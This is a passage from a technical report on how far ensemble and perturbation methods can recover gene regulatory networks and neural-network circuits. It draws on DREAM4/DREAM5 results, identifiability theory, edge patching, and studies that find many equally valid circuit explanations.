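Each method has a false edge in its top two, but their average puts both real edges first. Correlation and knockouts rank A→C too high because A affects C indirectly, through B. Regression corrects for this indirect effect but ranks D→C too high by chance. The other two methods offset that error in the average.

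If we replace regression with a second knockout method that gives the same ranking as the first, the average rank of A→C improves to 2.00 while A→B stays at 2.33. The false edge is now in second place because all three methods make the same mistake.

### The DREAM5 consensus

Marbach and colleagues averaged each edge's rank over the lists of all 29 teams. Compared with the 35 individual methods, this consensus network came first on the simulation, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, and its overall score was by far the best. Most methods were close to chance on yeast, so sixth place there is not much of an achievement. A few methods beat the consensus on *E. coli* or yeast, but nobody could have known beforehand which.

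The organisers also combined the methods of randomly selected teams. Combinations of only five methods did better on average than single methods, and combinations of 20 ranked first or second against their own members in 98% of cases. Even three methods could give a significant improvement if they were different enough. Three from different clusters in the principal component analysis did better together than three from the same cluster.

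Marbach and colleagues tested how much weak methods harm a consensus by starting with one that left out the five best and five worst methods. Adding the worst ones back made little difference, and they concluded that a consensus can tolerate up to about 20% poor methods. Adding the best ones back improved it substantially, so a consensus still needs good methods.

Five of the DREAM5 entries combined several analyses. They were more consistent across networks than other types of method but did not perform as well as the consensus, probably because the analyses they combined were too similar. One of them averaged the ranks from correlation, mutual information and CLR, which are all based on how closely two genes vary together.

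A consensus also cannot add information that the shared data lack. The researchers ran laboratory tests on 53 new edges that the *E. coli* consensus predicted for five transcription factors, and confirmed 23. For purR, which regulates a process active under many conditions, they confirmed 10 of 12. For rhaR, which controls the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose, they confirmed none, and no experiment in the dataset had specifically tested rhamnose. But missing conditions do not always prevent success. The dataset had no copper experiments either, yet they confirmed four of seven predictions for cueR, which responds to copper.

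### How much the errors cancel

A standard formula shows why the differences between methods matter so much. Suppose n methods each have a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With unrelated errors (ρ = 0), combining 20 methods reduces the variance to 5% of that of a single method. With ρ = 0.5, 20 methods reduce it only to 52.5%, and no number of methods can bring it below 50%. Three methods with ρ = 0.1 reach 40%, so three diverse methods can do better than any number of similar ones. The formula covers only random errors. If every method overrates an edge by the same amount, the average overrates it by that amount too.

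### Many samples, one method

A researcher can also combine many runs of a single method on different samples of the data. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) presents a general way to do this. The procedure repeatedly draws a random half of the data, runs a selection method such as sparse regression on it, and records which variables the method picks. It keeps the variables picked in a large enough share of the runs.

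They tried this on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, looking for genes that affect its production of vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six of the 4,088 genes, so that only those six could have a real connection with vitamin production. In ordinary sparse regression, three of the six didn't stand out from the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all among the six. When they also added random variation to the regression's penalties, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

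Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a limit on the expected number of false selections, E(V):

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

Here p is the number of candidate variables, q is the average number selected per run, and π is the share of runs in which a variable must appear to be kept. With 300 possible regulators, five selected per run and a π of 0.9, a target gene would have at most about 0.1 false regulators on average. The proof assumes the method is equally likely to pick any of the irrelevant variables. This is rarely true of genes, because the method is much more likely to wrongly pick a gene that shares a regulator with the target than an unrelated one.

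TIGRESS, which came third in DREAM5, applies stability selection to each target gene. Haury and colleagues repeatedly split the arrays into random halves, multiplied the transcription factors' levels by random weights, and used regression to pick five transcription factors, one at a time, on each half. They ran the regression 4,000 times per target gene for the simulation and 1,000 times for each organism. An edge's score was the share of runs that picked its transcription factor. They later found a better score, which is also higher when the factor is picked earlier. If a transcription factor is picked first in 57% of runs and among the first two in 81%, its new score over two steps is the average of those shares, 0.69.

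Resampling seems to have made a large difference in DREAM5. Marbach and colleagues report that the best regression methods all resampled the data and the worst did not. One reason is that when two transcription factors have nearly the same levels, sparse regression tends to select one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can reverse the selection. Over many runs, both get intermediate scores.

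But every run of TIGRESS makes the same assumptions, so its usual false edge, between two targets of the same regulator, can appear in most runs and get a high score. This may be why 1,000 runs did not prevent weak results on *E. coli* and yeast. Resampling reduces errors caused by the particular sample, while combining different methods can also reduce errors caused by a method's assumptions.

### Edges that every team missed

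Some edges may be impossible for any combination of methods to find. Siegenthaler and Gunawan (2014), in *Assessment of Network Inference Methods*, examined the 19 entries to DREAM4's 100-gene knockout contest. They cut each team's ranked list to the number of real edges in the network and identified the real edges missing from every list. They then worked out which of these were undecidable, meaning that even perfect knockout data on which genes respond could not show whether the edge exists. The last column below follows from their counts of all real edges.

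| Network | Real edges | Missed by every team | Undecidable, among those missed | Undecidable, among all real edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 32 | 56% | 47% |
| 2 | 249 | 78 | 83% | 76% |
| 3 | 195 | 50 | 86% | 82% |
| 4 | 211 | 61 | 75% | 82% |
| 5 | 193 | 65 | 58% | 69% |

Siegenthaler and Gunawan conclude that no method, including a consensus, should be expected to predict these undecidable edges accurately. Undecidable edges made up 56–86% of the edges that every team missed, but they were about as common among all real edges. Over the five networks, 28% of the undecidable edges and 27% of the others were missed by every team. The remaining undecidable edges each appeared in at least one team's predictions, perhaps because the team used the sizes of the responses or the time courses, or by luck. Noise and shared weaknesses in the methods therefore probably account for many of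 the edges that every team missed.

Undecidability explains the false edges better. The knockouts could not rule out about 60% of the stronger teams' false edges, compared with about 20% of the weaker teams'. The stronger teams' methods had mostly eliminated the avoidable mistakes. If those methods also chose the same undecidable edges, a consensus network would keep those false edges.

### Ensembles of circuits

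The closest counterpart to DREAM5 in circuit discovery is a 2025 shared task based on MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that three teams entered eight methods in its circuit track. Each entry needed either scores for all the edges or nine circuits per task, with between 0.1% and 50% of the model's components. The organisers measured the circuits' faithfulness on hidden test prompts and calculated two scores:

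- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better.
- CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does gets a better CPR but a worse CMD. One method can still do well on both metrics, because the benchmark builds a different circuit for each. It ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute values of those scores for CMD.

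Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered three combinations. One averages the scores of three gradient methods: EAP, the usual EAP-IG, and a version of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs. Another starts from EAP-IG's scores and refines them with edge pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. The last averages all four sets of scores. The team tested them on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small and a small Qwen model, and on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in the Qwen model:

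| | Names, GPT-2 (CPR) | Names, Qwen (CPR) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CPR) | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Three gradient methods averaged | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG refined by edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| All four averaged | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three gradient methods improved results on the names task but worsened them on the multiple-choice task, with no gain overall. Including edge pruning raised the average CPR by 0.24, but refining with edge pruning, without any averaging, accounts for 0.16 of that. The team also tuned the pruning separately for each model and task. The best combination only equalled EAP-IG alone on CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model.

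Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, ran a single method, EAP-IG, on ten bootstrap samples. In GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, 9.1% of the edges scored positive in some samples and negative in others. The team kept an edge only if a 95% confidence interval around its average score lay entirely on one side of a cutoff. On the validation prompts, this filter raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task but worsened CMD in four. For the Qwen model on names, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

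The filter is also weaker than it sounds. Nikankin and colleagues divide the spread of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of samples, so the interval shrinks as they draw more samples, even if the data are no better. With ten samples and a cutoff of zero, an edge passes if its average score is more than 0.62 standard deviations from zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an edge right at that threshold would have the wrong sign in about 27% of samples.

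The same team replaced the usual greedy search with an exact method for finding the set of edges with the highest total score. The totals rose considerably but faithfulness hardly improved, which suggests that the scores are the main problem. Arad and colleagues found that the best method in the circuit track depended on the measure.

### Are the gradient methods different enough?

The three gradient methods that Mondorf and colleagues averaged are closely related. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit discovery, explains that gradient methods all rely on a local linear approximation. ACDC and some optimisation methods relax this assumption but require more computation.

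Averaging methods can make an estimate worse, as in the earlier example of a component whose effect levels off. Patching it lowers the logit difference by 1, but EAP estimates no change and EAP-IG with five steps estimates a fall of 0.6. If the other version of EAP-IG also gives 0.6, the average of the three is 0.4, which is further from 1 than either version of EAP-IG alone. The errors can't cancel because all three methods underestimate the effect.

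Edge pruning runs the model with edges actually replaced, so it may make different mistakes. That would fit the improvement in CPR, but the evidence covers only three combinations of model and task, and the pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. A better test would follow DREAM5 and compare ensembles from one family of methods with ensembles of the same size from several families. Mondorf and colleagues also tried information flow routes but left them out because their results were clearly weaker than EAP-IG's. In DREAM5, weak methods did little harm among 20 or more others, but one weak method would have much more influence in an ensemble of four or five.

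### Is an averaged circuit still one mechanism?

Averaging makes sense for gene networks because all the methods estimate the same set of real edges. But a neural network may have several circuits that can each do the task. Suppose edges P and Q form one circuit and R and S another, and a discovery method finds the first in six runs out of ten and the second in the other four. Keeping only the edges that appear in every run leaves nothing. Keeping the three most frequent edges gives one complete circuit and half of the other.

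In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show that this is a practical problem. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that could still choose between "Mary" and "John" when every other edge was set to zero. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were right on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. Twenty runs from different random starting points gave circuits of about 990 edges each, with only 20 edges common to all. When they penalised overlap with earlier circuits, the number common to all fell to 11.

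Those 11 edges alone were still over 90% accurate, and three of them reached 86.7%. The three edges run from the input through the first MLP layer to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that in the full model this head makes the right name less likely. A likely explanation is that the head suppresses the names it reads. Without its query and key inputs, it attends equally to every position, so it suppresses "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". If so, the edges common to all the circuits would be a shortcut that works when the rest of the model is switched off, rather than the mechanism the model normally uses.

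Even these three core edges are not essential. When Chen and colleagues separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits that used none of them.

The size of the shared core also depends on what the circuits have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used edge pruning to find circuits that only had to choose the right name, and these shared 35 of their roughly 320 edges. Circuits that had to match all of the model's predicted probabilities shared 226 of roughly 500. A combined circuit is therefore more likely to describe a single mechanism if its members have to match the model's full output.

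Researchers can also combine circuits found with different settings of one method, or on different subsets of its data, as Anani and colleagues did for their certified circuits. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one attribution graph with nine settings and keeps the edges that survive all of them. If each setting were stricter than the last, these would be the same edges that survive the strictest setting, and combining would add nothing. *CIRCUS* avoids this by including settings with strict limits on nodes and loose limits on edges, and settings with the reverse.

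In a patching test, patching the consensus nodes shifted the model's answer 57% as far as patching every node that survived at least one pruning setting. Patching the same number of random nodes shifted it 20% as far. The best single setting for each prompt usually beat the consensus, but a researcher would not know in advance which setting that was. Since all the pruned versions come from the same graph, the consensus cannot correct errors in that graph.

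Makou and colleagues recommend a less strict rule of keeping the edges that most runs select. They tried a similar rule on subject–verb agreement in five Pythia models, combining circuits found with words of different frequencies. The shared edges recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model. In the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the two orders of the names, so it would be safer to combine the circuits for each order separately and test both results on new prompts.

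## Which edges can knockouts settle, even with perfect data?

Three genes are enough to show why so many edges in the DREAM4 networks were undecidable. Compare the cascade A→B→C with the feed-forward loop, which has an extra edge A→C. Suppose a biologist knocks out each gene in turn and records, without error, which other genes change:

| Gene knocked out | Cascade | Feed-forward loop |
|---|---|---|
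| A | B and C change | B and C change |
| B | C changes | C changes |
| C | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

The two columns are the same, so no method can use these data to tell the graphs apart, and more replicates would produce the same table. Statisticians call an edge identifiable if the data and assumptions determine whether it exists, given enough data of that kind. A→B is identifiable because B responds to the loss of A, and the only possible go-between, C, has no effect on B. B→C is identifiable for a similar reason, but A→C is not.

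### The smallest and largest possible graphs

The same argument works for any number of genes. Perfect knockout data of this kind amount to an accessibility matrix, which records for each pair of genes whether disturbing the first changes the second by any path. Suppose the network has no cycles and gene i affects gene j. If no third gene both responds to i and affects j, the effect must be direct, so the edge i→j exists. If there is such a gene, the effect could travel through it, and the matrix is the same with or without a direct edge.

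The true graph therefore lies between the transitive reduction, which contains only the edges that must exist, and the transitive closure, which has an edge for every effect, direct or indirect. Ud-Dean and Gunawan (2014) point out in *Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks* that if m edges belong to the closure but not to the reduction, each can be present or absent, which gives 2ᵐ possible graphs.

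If five genes, A to E, form a line in which each affects all the later ones, there are ten effects. The four edges between neighbours (A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E) are certain. Each of the other six possible edges could be present or absent, so 2⁶ = 64 graphs fit the data. With ten genes in a line, 9 edges are certain and 36 are undecided, so about 69 billion graphs fit. An algorithm that returns the sparsest graph, as Wagner's does, chooses it for its simplicity, and the data cannot confirm that choice.

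Longer cycles are harder to settle with knockouts. If the true graph is A→B→C→A, every knockout changes both of the other genes. The reverse cycle, A→C→B→A, gives the same result but shares no edge with the first, so knockouts can't confirm any edge. In total, 18 graphs on three genes fit this result. If five genes all affect one another, 565,080 graphs fit, compared with 64 for five genes in a line.

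A cycle also makes edges into it from outside uncertain. If a gene X affects all three genes in the cycle, X may act directly on any of them. Cycles of two genes are less of a problem, because if A and B affect each other and no other gene is involved, both A→B and B→A must exist.

### How much of DREAM4 was undecidable

Siegenthaler and Gunawan worked out these bounds for the 100-gene networks of DREAM4. They counted an edge as certain only if perfect data from single knockouts would prove it, and as possible if such data would not rule it out. The last column follows from their counts:

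| Network | Real edges | Certain | Possible | Undecided | Undecided edges that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 93 | 639 | 546 | 15% |
| 2 | 249 | 60 | 667 | 607 | 31% |
| 3 | 195 | 35 | 2,375 | 2,340 | 7% |
| 4 | 211 | 38 | 2,316 | 2,278 | 8% |
| 5 | 193 | 60 | 953 | 893 | 15% |

On average, 71.2% of the real edges were undecidable. Knockouts are much better at ruling edges out. Perfect data would exclude 9,261 of the 9,900 possible edges in network 1. The last column also supports the assumption behind down-ranking, since a method that rejected every undecided edge would be right about 69–93% of them. But it would lose 83 of the 176 real edges in network 1.

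Siegenthaler and Gunawan then rescored the contest, ignoring the undecidable edges. The best and worst teams stayed the same, but many others moved. In the 10-gene contest, the team in sixth place rose to second, while the teams in seventh and ninth fell to 20th and 25th out of 28. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.69 in the 10-gene contest and 0.92 in the 100-gene contest.

The 10-gene rankings may have changed so much partly because the new scoring left few real edges to find, only 16 across all five networks and just one in the third. Teams also get no credit under the new scoring for correctly inferring an undecidable edge from other evidence. Siegenthaler and Gunawan call their bounds pessimistic for this reason.

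### What the size of a response adds

The argument so far depends only on whether a gene responds, not on how much. In the numerical example at the start of this report, removing B took C from 6 to 0 in the cascade but from 7 to 1 in the feed-forward loop. A biologist who knows that the effects are linear can use such numbers to tell the two graphs apart.

Modular response analysis is a general method for doing this. As *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems* describes, it starts from the total effects of perturbing each gene and calculates the local strengths, which are the direct effects per unit of change. Let a be the strength of A→C and b the strength of B→C. In the feed-forward loop, removing A changes A by −1, B by −2 and C by −7. Removing B changes B by −2 and C by −6. This gives two equations:

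−7 = −a − 2b

−6 = −2b

The solution is b = 3 and a = 1, so the direct edge exists. In the cascade, C changes by −6 in both experiments, which gives b = 3 and a = 0. With n genes, each target has n − 1 unknown strengths and n − 1 other genes to perturb, so perturbing each gene on its own is normally enough. The method also works on networks with cycles.

The equations are exact only for linear systems. Suppose the true graph is a cascade with B = A + 1 and C = B². If A is 1, then B is 2 and C is 4. Removing A lowers B to 1 and C to 1, and removing B lowers C to 0. The equations become −3 = −a − b and −4 = −2b, so b = 2 and a = 1, and the method gives a direct edge from A to C that does not exist. If the biologist instead lowers each gene by 10%, the strength of this false edge shrinks from 1 to 0.1.

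This fits the conclusion of *Network inference from perturbation time course data* that a partial knockdown is often more informative than a full knockout. However, small changes are harder to separate from noise. *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem* (Borg, Colinge and Ravel, 2023) reports that noise already makes the classical method difficult to apply to networks of ten or more nodes. The paper's regression version can use replicates.

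Some pruning methods compare the sizes of associations without solving any equations. One such rule removes A→C if the total association between A and C is weaker than every step of an indirect path. Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas (2024), in *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology*, give an example in which this rule removes a real edge. Two indirect paths each add (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04 to the correlation between two variables, and a direct edge adds −0.1. The total is −0.02, which is weaker than every indirect step, so the rule deletes the direct edge even though its contribution is larger in size than that of both paths combined.

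The sign of a response, meaning whether expression rises or falls, can also help. If A activates B and B activates C, losing A should lower C. If C rises instead, the path through B can't explain the change. *TRaCE+* (Ud-Dean, Heise and colleagues, 2016) used these signs on simulated data for the DREAM4 networks and needed up to 19% fewer follow-up knockouts to reach a single graph. Signs don't help when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, as in the numerical example.

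### Knocking out two genes at once

A double knockout can settle the three-gene case without assuming linearity. The biologist compares cells that lack B with cells that lack both A and B. In the cascade, C is 0 in both, but in the feed-forward loop, C is 1 without B and 0 when both genes are missing, so A must affect C by a route that avoids B. Edge patching tests the same connection in a neural network while leaving B in place.

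Ud-Dean and colleagues call B a separatoid of the edge A→C, meaning a set of genes whose deletion cuts every path from A to C except the edge itself. A separatoid can contain several genes: if A also acts on C through D, the biologist has to delete B and D, and then A, to test the direct edge.

The number of genes that must be deleted together therefore depends on the network. Suppose the true graph for the five genes in a line is the chain A→B→C→D→E. In cells that lack B, deleting A doesn't affect C, D or E, which rules out A→C, A→D and A→E. Similarly, deleting B from cells that lack C rules out B→D and B→E, and deleting C from cells that lack D rules out C→E. These three double knockouts settle all six undecided edges. But if all ten possible edges exist, even all ten double knockouts leave A→D, A→E and B→E undecided, because at least two genes lie between the ends of each.

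Ud-Dean and Gunawan tested how often this happens. Their algorithm, TRaCE, calculates the bounds for the full network and for the network with each gene removed in turn. It accepts an edge that is certain in any of these versions and rejects one that any relevant version rules out. They gave it error-free results from all single and double knockouts of randomly generated networks. For 100 genes, there are 100 single and 4,950 double knockouts.

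Even so, 76% of the random 100-gene networks and 64% of the 10-gene ones were not fully determined. In a second set of networks, in which a few genes had very many connections, the figures were 75% and 79% respectively. These percentages include every network with at least one undecided edge. Networks with fewer edges than genes could usually be recovered completely.

Most double knockouts add little. For the known *E. coli* network, which has 1,565 genes and 3,758 edges, progress slowed sharply after Ud-Dean and Gunawan had used about 25 genes as the first of the two deletions. In a later test with the 100 most informative genes and no errors, 3,351 edges remained undecided. Choosing each experiment based on the results of the last is therefore more efficient. Ud-Dean and colleagues did this with noisy simulated data for the five 100-gene DREAM4 networks. They reached a single graph for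 every network and never had to delete more than four genes at once.

A single graph may still be wrong. When Ud-Dean and Gunawan added realistic noise to the single-knockout data for network 1, the number of undecided edges fell from 546 with perfect data to 136, but the noise hid many responses, and the analysis wrongly ruled out 44 of the 176 real edges. Adding all the double knockouts reduced the undecided edges to 27 but increased the wrongly excluded ones to 50. Most of the missed responses involved genes with several regulators, which had also caused trouble in DREAM3.

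### Genes with many targets

Real screens seldom include every gene, partly because cells cannot survive without some of them. In *Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies*, Blum, Heramvand and colleagues (2018) calculated the most such a screen could reveal. They assumed that effects are linear, that there is no noise, and that biologists can perturb the chosen genes as often and as strongly as they like. Unlike TRaCE, their analysis uses the size of each response, so the ambiguity comes from the unperturbed genes.

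Suppose A regulates B and C, and the biologist can perturb only A. B and C then always change in exact proportion to A, so the data can't show whether a change in C came from A or from B. If the biologist can also perturb B, B no longer changes in exact proportion to A, and the edge A→C becomes identifiable.

Hubs, which are genes with many targets, make this problem much more common. Suppose a perturbed hub has k targets that regulate nothing themselves. Under Blum and colleagues' criterion, the edge from the hub to one of these targets is identifiable only if the biologist also perturbs all the other k − 1. If a screen perturbs a random half of the genes, the chance of this is 50% for a hub with two such targets but 0.2% for a hub with ten. If it perturbs 90% of the genes, the chances are 90% and 39%.

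Genes with many regulators make edges less difficult to identify than genes that regulate many others. When Blum and colleagues reversed every arrow in networks with large hubs, so that the hubs received edges instead of sending them, more of the edges became identifiable. Gene networks scored poorly because they contain master regulators that control a large part of the genome. Concentrating the perturbations on those regulators made the results worse, since it left more of their targets unperturbed. One of the largest yeast datasets has measurements for 6,170 genes, but only 1,441 of them were knocked out. Blum and colleagues estimate that their method recovered from it fewer than 10% of the direct interactions.

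Choosing which genes to perturb can reduce the number of perturbations needed. *Identifiability and experimental design in perturbation studies* (Gross and Blüthgen, 2020) shows that for linear networks, determining which edge strengths are identifiable is a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network of limited capacity. When this method was used to choose perturbations for known human pathways, identifying every strength took on average less than a third as many perturbations as a random design. *Network Inference from Perturbation Data* (Groß, 2020) reports that combined perturbations reduced this fraction to below a quarter. These reductions depend on already knowing which edges exist, because the calculation starts from the network's wiring.

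### How many experiments a causal graph needs

Results from the general theory of causal experiments are far more encouraging. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first presented in 2005) shows that N − 1 experiments are enough to determine any acyclic graph of N variables if each experiment randomises one variable. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. For 100 variables, 99 single-variable experiments are enough, or 7 if each can randomise several variables.

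The second figure is so low because one experiment can test many pairs. For example, eight variables can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, and three experiments can randomise the variables with a 1 in the first, second and third digit respectively. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one variable of the pair and leaves the other free to respond. A fourth experiment, which randomises nothing, shows which variables are directly connected.

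These experiments succeed where thousands of knockouts can fail because they use the variation within each experiment. Randomising A gives it different values in different samples, so the researcher can compare samples that have the same value of B. Among those samples, A and C are unrelated if the graph is a cascade, and still related if it is a feed-forward loop. A knockout doesn't allow this comparison because it sets A to zero in every sample. Eberhardt and colleagues note that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising it. The comparison also requires B to vary for reasons other than A. If B is always exactly 2A, samples with the same value of B also have the same value of A.

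The theory also makes the strong assumptions that the graph has no cycles, that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, and that the selection of samples introduces no bias. It assumes there is enough data to know exactly which variables are statistically independent. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only because a connection is missing, never because two paths happen to cancel. But gene networks contain cycles, and a study that measures only RNA probably misses some common causes.

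Researchers who cannot run every experiment can still work out which graphs remain possible. Without interventions, A→B→C, A←B→C and A←B←C are indistinguishable, because in each one A and C are related overall but unrelated among samples with the same B. Graphs that cannot be told apart in this way form a Markov equivalence class. If the researcher randomises A, B responds only in the first graph, so the other two remain indistinguishable and form a smaller class. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) describes these smaller classes for any set of interventions. According to *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013), under faithfulness the graph with the fewest edges that can represent the data belongs to the same class as the true graph.

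In this theory, the statistics of undisturbed samples show which variables are directly connected, and interventions are needed to find the directions. Knockouts show which gene is upstream, but often not whether the connection is direct. This is a good reason to combine knockouts with undisturbed samples, as Shojaie and colleagues did.

The combination is sensitive to errors in measuring the intermediate gene, B. With such errors, samples with the same measured B can differ in their true B, so A helps to predict C even in a cascade. Blum and colleagues show that standard methods then infer a direct edge from A to C.

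With weaker assumptions, the number of experiments becomes impractical. In *The Computational and Experimental Complexity of Gene Perturbations for Regulatory Network Search*, Danks, Glymour and Spirtes allowed cycles and edges whose effect is visible only when other genes are in a particular state. For example, a gene might activate its target only while a third gene is switched off. To rule out such an edge, a biologist has to test it against every combination of the other genes being normal, deleted or overexpressed. In the worst case, nine genes require 472,392 experiments. Danks and colleagues found at least 10¹⁸ networks consistent with real yeast data on nine genes from ten experiments. They concluded that perturbations are useful for confirming a network found by other means, but not for searching for one.

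## Does full access to a neural network remove the ambiguity?

Full access removes the ambiguity about a single edge. Single knockouts cannot distinguish the cascade from the feed-forward loop even with perfect data, but edge patching can, because it changes what A passes to C without changing B.

Suppose again that B = 2A, and that C is 3B in the cascade and 3B + A in the loop. A is 1 on the clean prompt and 4 on the counterfactual prompt. The value of C then depends on which edges carry the counterfactual value of A:

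| Edges patched | C in the cascade | C in the feed-forward loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| A→C | 6 | 10 |
| A→B | 24 | 25 |
| Both | 24 | 28 |

Patching A→C has no effect in the cascade and raises C by 3 in the loop. The run has no noise, so even a much smaller change would show that the edge affects C. In the loop, the effects of the two edges, 3 and 18, add up to the total effect of 21.

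A transformer needs a few more steps, because every later component can read what A adds to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues first record all the heads' outputs on both prompts. They then run the clean prompt with A's output replaced by its output from the other prompt and the other heads frozen at their clean values, and save C's resulting activation. Finally, they run the clean prompt again with C set to this saved activation and everything after it computed normally.

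*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any set of paths. It rewrites the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For the loop, this gives C = 3 × 2A₁ + A₂, where A₁ feeds the path through B and A₂ feeds the direct edge. The researcher can then set the two copies separately. The paper shows that the result is a version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

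Edge patching also resolves cases that double knockouts cannot. If five genes have all ten possible forward edges, performing every double knockout still leaves three edges undecided. In a neural network with the same structure, researchers can measure all ten with ten edge patches. But because the network is nonlinear, each measurement applies only to the prompts used.

### Exact measurements still leave a choice

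The researcher still has to decide which edges matter for a behaviour, and the weights alone are a poor guide. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes "interference weights", which arise because many features share the residual stream's limited dimensions. As a result, two components that never interact on real text can still have a large weight between them.

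Patching gives a better guide, but someone still has to decide how much of an effect an explanation must account for. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known explanation of how models repeat earlier text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". According to the explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" finds the token marked with "N" and copies it. In a two-layer model, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Allowing more paths through the first layer raised this to 48.6%. The explanation is partly right, but the network has no natural cutoff for calling an explanation complete.

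The choice of metric can also decide whether a component seems important. Suppose some prompts ask which of two animals is bigger, others ask which is smaller, and some components favour common words. These components affect the answer to every prompt, so they seem important if the researcher averages the absolute changes from patching. If the researcher compares only the average loss before and after patching, their effects on the two kinds of prompt cancel and they seem unimportant.

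The result also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Giving the same neurons their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The model seems to need a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal is related to the particular capital. A researcher could therefore include the neurons in a circuit for capital cities under the first test and exclude them under the second.

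### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

A researcher who has fixed all these choices may still find several explanations that pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "x or y, but not both", as "x without y, or y without x", or in many other ways. The researchers wanted to know which of these the network used, and where.

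They first looked for circuits by running every possible subgraph on its own, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Requiring the labels of later neurons to be consistent with those of earlier ones still left an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

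They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could represent its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with those from a run on another input and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

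As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity causes part of the ambiguity.

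The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers with everything else removed, so it may have worked in a way the intact network never does. Some circuits may also differ only in edges that do nothing. The interchange test is stricter because the rest of the network keeps running, but it still did not narrow the candidates to one algorithm.

### Redundant neurons in language models

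Yavuz looked for the same problem in three language models with one to two billion parameters, using two-step questions. One question goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

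Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that reversed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each reversed the answer.

The neurons' effects roughly added up, which explains much of this. A model that summed them, with one scaling factor, accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 and patching any one of six neurons reduces the lead by 2. Patching any three then reverses the answer, so two separate groups of three can each reverse it. If the lead is 7, it takes four neurons, and any two groups of four must overlap. This fits Yavuz's data, in which separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a small lead but only 4 of the 13 with a large one. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line after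 seeing some of the results.

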